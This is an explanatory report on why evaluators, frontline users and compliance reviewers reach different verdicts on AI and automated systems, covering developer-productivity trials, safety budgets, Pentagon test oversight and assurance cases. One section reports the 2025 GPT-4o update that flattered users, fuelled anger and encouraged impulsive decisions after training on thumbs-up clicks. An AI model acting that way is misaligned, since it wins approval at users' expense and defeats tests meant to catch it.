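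Screen recordings suggest how the developers could have misjudged how long their work took. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, which AI visibly speeds up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

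Testing only the code could also have misled an evaluator. In preliminary work on some of the same projects, METR found that an AI agent working alone could often write code that did its main job, but it typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. An automated test that only runs the code would pass this work, but the project's maintainers would send it back.

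The trial covered 16 people who knew large, old projects very well, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying its results to beginners or new projects. It also tested models from early 2025, which are now far out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) discusses a second trial, which METR began in August 2025. In that trial, ten developers from the first took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

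METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, probably because they understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back tasks for the same reason. Users' enthusiasm for AI therefore made the trial harder to run and removed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

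METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot did not compare working with AI to working without it, but experienced developers are very probably faster with today's tools than without them.

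They may misjudge the gain, however. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast. When asked instead about the value of their work, respondents gave median answers of only 1.4 to 2 times. These answers need not conflict, because a researcher might use AI to make a chart in an hour that would once have taken a week, but nobody would have spent a week on it. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

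The same gap appears when employers look at finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code, but their output of new software did not rise as much. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. An evaluator scoring separate skills, a developer judging an afternoon's work and a manager counting finished products can therefore all be right about the same tool and still disagree about how much it helps.

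### When users like an answer that is bad for them

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sycophantic model that flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

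Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the experts' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

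The A/B test measured what users did straight away: whether they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, which of two answers they preferred and how much they used the model. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to quit their job can rate the answer in a second, but may need a year to find out whether it was good advice. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, reproduces a statement in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

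The A/B test had another weakness. For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the model's training signals, and it then used the same kind of clicks to judge whether the training had worked. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in such a test whether or not its answers were good.

A compliance check might not have helped either. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But none of the company's pre-release checks tested for it, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. A reviewer who confirmed that the model had passed every required test would have approved it.

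The case is weak evidence that companies should listen to their expert testers. The testers did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI has not said how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless. If they have doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one were little sign of a problem. The whole account also comes from OpenAI, which published no figures from the A/B test.

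OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release and might let volunteers try some models early. Volunteers could describe what bothers them instead of clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they would still give their opinions within days.

### When the groups pay for different mistakes

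The radiologists in the invented screening programme ignored most alerts because five in six were false. Whether this was sensible depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If they acted on every alert, they would follow up 980 healthy patients to find 184 sick ones, or 5.3 healthy patients for each sick one. They should act on every alert if finding a case does more than 5.3 times as much good as an unnecessary follow-up does harm. This is almost certainly true for a dangerous but treatable cancer.

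But these errors affect radiologists and patients differently. An unnecessary follow-up takes up a radiologist's afternoon, while a missed cancer harms the patient, perhaps years later. The compliance reviewer may worry most about an alert that nobody signed. Each group can interpret the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity according to its own priorities.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, put such costs into a formula. A person either accepts the AI's answer or works out the case alone. A correct final answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. Working out the case costs λ points of effort, and the person gets it right with probability *a*. If the AI's answer has a probability *q* of being right, then accepting it is worth *q* − β(1 − *q*) on average, and working out the case is worth *a* − β(1 − *a*) − λ. Accepting is at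 least as good when

*q* ≥ *a* − λ / (1 + β)

Suppose a person is always right when they do the work themselves (*a* = 1), but doing it loses them half a point (λ = 0.5). If a wrong answer loses 1 point, they should accept any answer that is at least 75 per cent likely to be right. If it loses 9 points, they should require 95 per cent. Two users could therefore agree that an AI's answers are 90 per cent reliable, yet only the one facing the smaller loss should use it.

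The formula also explains why the most accurate AI may not be the best one to work with. Suppose a hospital can choose between two tools for 100 cases. Both report honestly how sure they are, and a wrong answer loses 1 point:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the tool is certain, and right | 40 | 60 |
| Other cases | 60, of which it gets 70% right | 40, of which it gets 50% right |
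| Accuracy of the tool alone | 82% | 80% |
| Points from answers the doctor accepts | 40 | 60 |
| Points from cases the doctor works out | 30 | 20 |
| Total points | 70 | 80 |

Tool A scores higher on the evaluator's test. But its extra correct answers come in cases where its confidence is too low for the doctor to rely on it, so the doctor has to work them out anyway. With Tool B, the doctor has 20 fewer cases to work out. Bansal and colleagues compare this to tennis, where the top-ranked singles player isn't necessarily the best doubles partner.

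In one study, researchers tried to build better AI teammates by training models to maximise the team's points instead of accuracy. On a dataset they had constructed to illustrate the idea, a simple model's accuracy fell from 85.8 to 69.3 per cent, while the team's average score rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On four real datasets, which covered credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths, the team score predicted from the models' own stated probabilities usually rose, but the team's actual score fell in all eight comparisons.

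The researchers ran these experiments with a simulated user instead of real people. The simulated user always makes the best choice and believes whatever confidence the AI reports, while real users often rely on AI in the wrong cases. Their argument establishes that the most accurate model isn't necessarily the best teammate, but not how often this happens. Their training method did not produce better teammates on real data.

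### Has anyone tested one system on all three groups?

No published study seems to have compared the verdicts of evaluators, users and compliance reviewers on the same system. Even comparisons between two kinds of evidence are rare. METR knows of only one study of AI and productivity that collected both survey answers and measured results from the same people, its own 2025 trial with 16 developers.

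The real cases can't show how often the groups disagree, because a system that works and has all three groups' approval doesn't prompt an inquiry. People wrote about the 737 MAX because it crashed and about the GPT-4o update because OpenAI withdrew it.

A hospital network could fill this gap with products it was already planning to buy. For each of 20 tools, it could ask a test engineer, a group of radiologists and a compliance officer to record a verdict without seeing the others'. It could then use each tool in a limited trial, whatever the verdicts, unless someone had found a serious danger. After following patients for two years, the network would know how often the groups had disagreed and whose verdicts had best predicted the results.

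## How do the three sets of criteria compete for a safety budget?

Gathering evidence for all three groups takes money and staff time, and adds weeks to the schedule. A safety budget has to cover testing, user trials, documentation and safeguards, and when it runs short, someone has to decide which group gets less evidence than it asked for.

### What each group would buy

Evaluators would spend the budget on test runs, simulators and recording equipment. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense also recommends stand-in vehicles, exercises that combine real equipment with simulated forces, and "cognitive instrumentation", which roughly means recording what a system perceived and decided.

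Frontline users would spend the safety budget on trials in real working conditions, training and better interfaces. Plummer also wants Congress to give military units their own money to test and adapt AI in the field. He recalls new radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in use. Compliance reviewers would pay for documentation, audits and legal review.

### A budget that is $199,000 short

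Suppose the company that makes the hospital's medicine robot has $1 million to prepare it for sale. Its evaluators want to show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot fails dangerously on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000. This takes 2,995 test trips without a dangerous failure, which cost $599,000 at $200 each. The nurses want a trial with 60 users. Training, shift cover and time on a mock ward cost $5,000 per user, or $300,000 in total. The lawyers want another $300,000 for the technical file, an outside audit and legal review. Together these requests come to $1,199,000, which is $199,000 over budget.

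| Option | Test trips | Users in trial | Legal file | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,995 | 60 | Yes | $1,199,000 |
| Relax the bound to 1 in 500 | 1,497 | 60 | Yes | $899,400 |
| Drop the user trial | 2,995 | None | Yes | $899,000 |
| Drop the legal file | 2,995 | 60 | No | $899,000 |
| Relax the bound to 1 in 668 | 2,000 | 60 | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| Shrink the user trial | 2,995 | 20 | Yes | $999,000 |

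Halving the tests, dropping the users and dropping the lawyers each save about $300,000, so cost alone is no reason to prefer one of these cuts.

Relaxing the bound means the company knows less about the robot, though the robot is no more dangerous. A robot that fails on 1 trip in 600 has an 8 per cent chance of completing 1,497 trips without a failure, and less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 2,995.

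Shrinking the user trial also makes its result less precise. If 45 of 60 nurses respond correctly to the robot's alarm, the true share is probably between 63 and 84 per cent. If 15 of 20 do, the proportion is the same but the range widens to between 53 and 89 per cent.

### Why the legal file usually survives

Most companies would probably cut the tests or the user trial before the legal file. A company can still learn something from fewer tests or a trial with fewer nurses, but if the law requires a complete file, it can't sell its robot with only two thirds of the documents. An outsider can also quickly spot a missing document and find out who was responsible for it. If the company skips the user trial, nobody sees the mistakes it would have revealed until nurses make them on real wards.

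The law can even make the other cuts easier. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets providers choose their own thresholds, so the company could set a threshold of 1 in 500 in its plan instead of 1 in 1,000 and still produce a complete file with half the tests. It might also argue that a stop button and a warning in the manual provide human oversight, without watching a nurse use them.

The law protects funding for compliance documents only while it applies. When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, it gave companies a reason to delay the documents those rules require.

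The fifteen people McCormack and colleagues interviewed described similar pressures. Six mentioned too little time or money to test for bias and reduce it, and six described a conflict between fairness and profit. Thirteen said that companies were rushing to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. These counts show that people notice a shortage, but they don't measure its size.

### What will compliance cost?

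Forecasts of what the AI Act will cost vary widely. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that a provider would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to bring an average high-risk system, worth €170,000, into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have it checked. Together, these costs equal 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. The Commission expected organisations using such a system to spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

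*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimates that the Act would cost a smaller business with one high-risk system up to €400,000, and the European economy €31 billion over five years. Mueller wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that criticised the Act.

Much of the gap between the estimates for a single system comes from the quality management system the Act requires. The study behind the Commission's figures estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on that study, replied that Mueller had treated the worst case as typical. They argued that many companies already have such procedures and that most AI isn't high-risk.

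Both sides could be right about different companies. A medical-device maker with 50 products and an established quality system might pay little more than the Commission's estimate for each new product. A start-up with one product would have to recover the whole cost of its procedures from that product's sales. All these forecasts concern the 2021 draft, and the high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody has been able to compare the forecasts with the actual cost of full compliance.

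### Which evidence is worth paying for?

The robot's maker could compare its options by the harm that each would prevent. For a test or trial, that is:

expected harm prevented = chance that a problem exists × chance that the work reveals it × chance that somebody then fixes it × harm if nobody does

Suppose the robots will make 100,000 trips a year. The company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that would cause a dangerous failure on 1 trip in 1,000, or 100 a year. The first 1,497 test trips would reveal this flaw 78 per cent of the time. Another 1,498 would raise that to 95 per cent. The company also thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that nurses will mishandle the alarm, causing 50 dangerous failures a year, and that a trial with 60 nurses would reveal this 80 per cent of the time. Assume that it fixes whatever it finds:

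| Spending | Cost | Calculation | Failures prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,497 test trips | $299,400 | 0.10 × 0.78 × 100 | 7.8 |
| Next 1,498 test trips | $299,600 | 0.10 × 0.17 × 100 | 1.7 |
| Trial with 60 nurses | $300,000 | 0.30 × 0.80 × 50 | 12.0 |

The company should relax the bound and keep the nurses. The second half of the testing costs as much as the first but prevents less than a quarter as much harm, because the first half would already have revealed most flaws of this size.

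These probabilities are guesses, so the company should check how wrong they would have to be to change its choice. The user trial prevents more harm than the extra tests if the chance of a problem with the alarm is above about 4 per cent, so people who disagree about whether it is 20 or 40 per cent can still agree on how to spend the money.

The third term in the formula, the chance that somebody fixes the problem, is easy to forget. Economists call the expected benefit of learning something before a decision the value of information. If no possible result would change what anyone does, this value is zero. A company gains nothing from a user trial on Friday if it has already promised to deliver the robot on Monday whatever the nurses say. Boeing's simulator test of the 737 MAX couldn't affect the regulator's or the airlines' decisions, because Boeing didn't give them the result.

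Safeguards don't depend on a later decision in this way. A laser scanner that stops the robot before it hits somebody works even if the company never discovers why the robot was heading for them.

By this measure, the legal file may do badly. It prevents harm if writing it uncovers a problem, or if fear of a lawsuit makes the company more careful, but much of the $300,000 pays for recording what the company already knows. The file is worth much more commercially, because without it the company may not be able to sell any robots. It can therefore be sensible for the company to protect the file's funding even if patients would gain more from another user trial.

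### Why effort moves to what managers can measure

Even if a company did these sums, its staff could still neglect the most useful work, because people respond to what their managers reward. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains why with a model in which an employer wants an employee to do several jobs but can't measure the results of all of them equally well.

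The simplest case has two jobs that are equally tiring. Let α₁ be the extra pay for an hour of work on the first job, and α₂ the extra pay for an hour on the second. The employee will willingly divide their time between them only if

α₁ = α₂

If one of two jobs pays better, a worker can earn more for the same total effort by moving an hour to that job. If nobody can measure the second job, the employer can't reward it, so its bonus rate, α₂, is zero. Any bonus for the first job then draws effort away from the second.

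Suppose the robot company's safety manager spends 20 hours a week on the legal file and 20 watching nurses use the robot. The company then introduces a bonus for finished documents that works out to $50 per hour of work, so the manager gives up $50 for every hour spent with the nurses. In the model, the manager moves all 40 hours to the file, and the company gets twice as much paperwork but learns nothing about how the nurses use the robot.

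Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay a fixed salary with no bonus, if people will do a reasonable amount of work without one. Another solution is to give hard-to-measure work and easily measured work to different people. The safety manager could be paid for documents if a colleague on a fixed salary spent time with the nurses.

Plummer makes a similar claim about institutions. He writes that when priorities conflict at the Pentagon, "bureaucratic gravity" favours what is easiest to measure and defend in a programme review over what matters in combat. He gives no figures, and Holmström and Milgrom model a simplified employee with no professional conscience, so neither source shows how much money moves in practice. But their model explains how Plummer could be right even if every official means well.

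It also suggests a problem with Plummer's own remedy, which is to make AI programmes pass an assessment of operators' trust before they go into production. Any pass mark for trust would reward flattering demonstrations as well as better systems.

### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

In 1983 the US Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which gave the job of checking weapons tests to people who didn't have to deliver the weapons. Holmström and Milgrom would later recommend a similar division of work. Operational tests show how a weapon performs with ordinary troops in realistic conditions. The armed services run most of these tests, while the office reviews their plans and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress.

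The office had also begun to work on AI. It wrote the Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The acting head of its directorate for emerging technologies co-sponsored Freeman and Kerr's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024).

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to lose its contractors within seven days. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

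Hegseth did not mention Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system. But *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the office's plans to oversee the system's testing had helped to trigger the cut.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former officials disagreed about the cut to the Defense Department's testing office. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thought the office valuable but burdensome, and said that scaling it back might make some sense because its role had grown. William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying under President Biden, replied that neither a programme's managers nor the weapon's builders could be relied on to say whether they had tested it properly. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, summed up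 his suspicion of the motive as "No testers, no failures."

Hegseth later defended a broader overhaul of weapons buying by arguing that delay is dangerous too. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The argument is reasonable in principle, since soldiers who wait an extra year for a better drone must fight with the old one. But it supports cutting a particular test only if waiting would cause more harm than the test would prevent, and Hegseth's memo contains no such comparison.

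**The savings.** The operational-test account in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget document that uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department, shows how much has changed so far:

| Fiscal year | Operational testing | Live-fire testing | Test activities and analyses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $136.2m | $109.6m | $102.9m | $348.7m |
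| 2026, enacted | $151.5m | $108.1m | $76.5m | $336.1m |
| 2027, requested | $101.4m | $11.0m | None | $112.4m |

Congress kept most of the money in place for 2026. It provided about $18 million more than the White House had requested, according to ArcaMax, and negotiators recorded their concern about the loss of staff. The account therefore fell by less than $13 million. The 2027 request is much lower, but it is still $236 million below the 2025 level, less than the $300 million Hegseth gave. He may have counted savings elsewhere in the budget. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, were still asking which analysis had produced his figure (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

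In 2025, this account received about $1 of every $411 that the department spent on research, development and testing. Under the 2027 request, it would receive $1 of every $3,059, partly because the total would more than double. The armed services also pay for tests from their own budgets, so these figures cover only independent oversight.

**The staff.** The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the effects in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It counted authorised civilian posts by area:

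| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Military Times gives the starting number as 126, perhaps because GAO's table omits some directorates that the office abolished, such as emerging technologies. The table shows that the losses were uneven across teams. By January 2026, the cyber team had regained nearly all its posts, while the land weapons team had 5 of its original 19.

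The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Not all of this was due to the cut, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. Staff told GAO that they each had to oversee more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know. For about two months they also had trouble getting test data, because Hegseth had stopped the contract for managing it. But GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

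GAO reported a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a weapon that had done so. Some of its evidence came from the office's staff, who had an interest in defending their jobs, though the number of posts and the length of the list don't depend on their opinions. The lack of a known failure isn't very reassuring, because the office that would have documented one had lost half its civilian posts. By the end of July 2026, the office had also removed its public annual reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

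Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reports that Warren and Norcross said the cut to the office put oversight of about $74.5 billion of spending at risk. If that spending covers the same period as the cut's $300 million saving, the lost oversight would have paid for itself by preventing the waste of 0.4 per cent of the spending. That is a small share, and the calculation leaves out any lives saved. But nobody has published an estimate of how much waste the office prevented, so 0.4 per cent is only a break-even figure.

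The cut fits poorly with Plummer's claim, because test results are among the easiest evidence to measure and defend, and the Pentagon cut the people who check them. However, officials could measure the savings even more easily, since salaries and contracts appear in a budget and the failures that testing prevented do not. LaPlante thought the office got much of its influence from its annual report, because journalists and Congress paid attention to it. Without public reports, officials have less reason to worry about a bad test result, and Hegseth has made speed of delivery the department's "organizing principle".

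None of these figures shows how any organisation divides an AI safety budget between tests, user trials and legal work. The Pentagon's operational-test account has no separate line for AI or for any of these three activities. GAO's table counts posts instead of money, and the European forecasts cover only compliance. If companies published what they spend on each activity for each AI product, outsiders could see whether user trials lose money to legal work.

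### Spending that serves more than one group

The end of contractor support at the test office also affected research on users, because an evaluator's budget can fund work that users need too. One of the contractors, the Institute for Defense Analyses, published Tate's definitions of trust and developed the TOAST questionnaire for operators. Within days of the memo, the institute told CBS News that it had decided to reduce its workforce.

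Logging is probably the cheapest safety measure that can serve all three groups. A compliance reviewer needs the robot's logs to establish who did what, an evaluator can use them to reconstruct a failure, and nurses can use them to prove that the robot keeps sounding false alarms. But the logs serve all three only if the company decides early what to record. Otherwise, an engineer might store every motor command and forget to store what was on the nurse's screen.

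A realistic user trial can save much more. Suppose each of the 60 nurses sends the robot on 25 trips during the trial, and technicians record them all. That gives 1,500 trips, so the evaluators need only 1,495 more to reach 2,995:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Legal file | $300,000 |
| Trial with 60 nurses, including 1,500 trips | $300,000 |
| 1,495 further test trips | $299,000 |
| Total | $899,000 |

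The company now gets everything the three groups wanted and has $101,000 left, some of which it could spend on better logging. The lawyers can also put the trial in their file as evidence that people can oversee the robot.

The evaluators should accept these 1,500 trips only if they meet the usual conditions for counting clean runs. For example, the evaluators must count a trip as a failure if a nurse steps in to prevent a collision. The hardest condition is keeping the robot the same, because user trials are meant to find things to change. If the designers only reword the alarm, the earlier trips may still be good evidence about how the robot drives, but not if the designers change its steering.

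A trial that all three departments want may still go unfunded. Suppose it costs $300,000 and is worth $150,000 to each department. Its total value of $450,000 exceeds its cost, but no department would pay for it alone, and each has a reason to wait for the others. Somebody above them has to fund it from a common budget.

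## Can one system satisfy all three groups?

Whether one system can satisfy evaluators, users and compliance reviewers depends on how their criteria conflict. Some conflicts can be resolved with more money, a better design or a narrower use, but others can't because no design could meet all the criteria for the intended use.

### Solvable and unsolvable conflicts

The conflict over the hypothetical screening tool from an earlier section can be resolved. The evaluators are satisfied with its accuracy, but the radiologists ignore most of its alerts because only 16 per cent are correct.

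Suppose the radiologists would take the alerts seriously if half the alerts were right. The hospital could use a better model that raises fewer false alerts, or pay for a second test to weed them out. It could also keep the same tool and use it only for patients at higher risk. If about 10 per cent of those patients were sick, instead of 2 per cent, half the alerts would be right, provided the tool works equally well on them. But people at lower risk would lose any benefit from the tool.

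Suppose a warship sailing alone has an automatic gun for shooting down missiles. A missile skimming the waves comes over the horizon 20 kilometres away at 1,000 metres per second, so it arrives in 20 seconds. The crew want the gun to fire before the missile hits them, but the navy's lawyers will approve the gun only if an officer decides on every shot. Tests show that officers need 30 seconds to tell a missile from a friendly aircraft. This conflict is unsolvable, because the missile arrives 10 seconds before an officer can decide.

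The navy could approve the gun only against slow drones. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 400 seconds to cover the same distance, which gives an officer plenty of time. The navy would still have to pay for trained officers to keep watch day and night, so the conflict would remain, but it would be solvable. The ship would also need another defence against missiles.

Alternatively, the lawyers could let the captain switch the gun to automatic for an hour in a particular area, instead of requiring a decision on every shot. All three groups could then accept the gun, but only because the lawyers had relaxed their criterion.

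### Three arguments in one case

Even when a conflict can be resolved, somebody has to convince each group that the solution works. The main tool is the assurance case, a written, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Tate notes that safety and cybersecurity engineers use assurance cases routinely, and the Department of Defense recommends them for autonomous systems.

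An assurance case starts with a top claim about the system and its use, then breaks it into sub-claims that would together make it true. Each sub-claim needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. A careful author also lists defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail.

Tate argues that different audiences need different arguments and evidence. The company selling a self-driving car wants to know that it will make a profit without too much legal risk. Buyers want value for money, and regulators want to know that the car obeys the law. An explanation that helps a driver decide when to rely on the car will generally not satisfy a regulator. Tate would therefore replace general calls for trust with a list of who needs to be convinced of which claim, by what evidence and with how much confidence.

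For the hospital's medicine robot, the top claim might be: "The robot is acceptable for carrying medicines on wards 1 to 6, by day, with trained nurses." The case could then have a branch for each group:

| | Evaluators | Nurses | Compliance reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-claim | The robot fails dangerously on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000 | At least three nurses in four respond correctly to its alarm | Someone is answerable for every trip |
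| Evidence | 2,995 test trips without a dangerous failure | A trial in which 54 of 60 nurses responded correctly | Logs and a list of named staff |
| Argument | A robot that failed more often would be very unlikely to complete them all | The result is too high to be a plausible fluke | The logs link each trip to a named person |
| Defeater | All the trips took place in summer, when the floors were dry | The nurses knew that someone was watching | The logs omit what was on the nurse's screen |

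The hospital can respond to a defeater by gathering more evidence, changing the robot, narrowing the top claim or openly accepting the risk. If nobody has tested the robot on wet floors, for example, the hospital could limit the claim to dry ones until somebody does.

Three separate files would make it harder to see how the branches depend on one another, even though they could contain the same evidence. If the nurses find the alarm so annoying that they tape over the speaker, people in the corridor get no warning. The evaluators' figure of 1 in 1,000 may then no longer hold, because the alarm was working on all their test trips. Tate thinks specialists can assess safety and performance separately for a toaster or a telephone, but not for a complex autonomous system, where each affects the other.

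A joint case also shows how doubts add up. If the hospital thinks each of the three sub-claims has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true could be as low as 85 per cent.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The year before, contractors had completed an assurance case for the aircraft, known as a safety case, which concluded that it was safe.

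Haddon-Cave led the official review of the accident, which reported in 2009. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he explained that the military had outsourced the whole safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. None of the people who operated or maintained Nimrods at their home base took part, and very few knew that it existed. The case was signed off during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon", although 40 per cent of the risks were still open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case did not address the lack of a fire-suppression system in a bay where fuel could meet very hot pipes.

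The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Another extract from the review, in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But by 2006 the aircraft was older and the military was flying it much harder. As with the medicine robot's test trips, a good record is strong evidence only while the machine and its use stay much the same.

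Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents to satisfy a rule, and auditors checked the process more than the content. The writers tried to show that a system was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, so the cases tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies". He also warned about goal-structuring notation, a way of drawing an assurance case as linked boxes. Some of these diagrams were yards long, and their complexity gave people false comfort.

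Haddon-Cave points out that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard much the same complaints about railway safety cases.

The sketch for the medicine robot could go wrong in the same way. Its top claim is that the robot is acceptable, so the people writing it may look mainly for supporting evidence. Each department could also tick off its own branch without reading the others.

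Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly. The review proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", shortening them and writing them in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. Two safety engineers at the University of York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, suggested arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and stating where more work is needed. Kelly added that a safety case needs both a writer and someone with the skills to challenge its assumptions, and that the challenger is too often missing.

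In an earlier speech, published by the UK Judiciary as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said the government had accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations. The government's acceptance shows that officials found the criticism convincing, but not that Risk Cases prevent accidents.

Listing defeaters should help, since "fuel may leak onto a hot pipe" would have been an obvious one for the Nimrod. But people who already believe an aircraft is safe may list only defeaters they can easily dismiss. The hospital would do better to have the list written by someone who gains from finding a flaw, such as a nurse who will work beside the robot.

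### A system that takes control from the pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) eventually gained the trust of engineers, pilots and the officials who approved it. It is conventional software without machine learning, but it requires a great deal of trust because it takes control of a fighter jet away from the pilot.

Auto GCAS prevents crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or has passed out during a hard turn. The Air Force estimated that these crashes accounted for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities and 26 per cent of F-16 losses (*USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

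*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how the system works. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects the aircraft's path and compares that path with the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot.

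Earlier systems only warned the pilot, who might be unconscious. They also gave so many unnecessary warnings that pilots learned to "tune out" (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998, *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*).

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their priorities:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

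Preventing crashes is the system's purpose, but it ranks last among the priorities. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that pilots turn off a system that keeps interfering, and it then protects nobody. For example, a system that could prevent 98 per cent of crashes, but that pilots left on for only half their flights, would prevent about 49 per cent. A less sensitive system that prevented 90 per cent and stayed on all the time would save many more lives.

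### How early is too early?

In 1997 the American team and Sweden ran flight tests to learn when pilots would regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance. Pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated how anxious they felt. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

Earlier researchers had measured nuisance by height above the ground, but this team used time. A jet descending at 200 metres per second falls 300 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 20 metres per second falls 30, so the same height can be dangerous for one and comfortable for the other. The team found that pilots would accept a recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would clear the ground.

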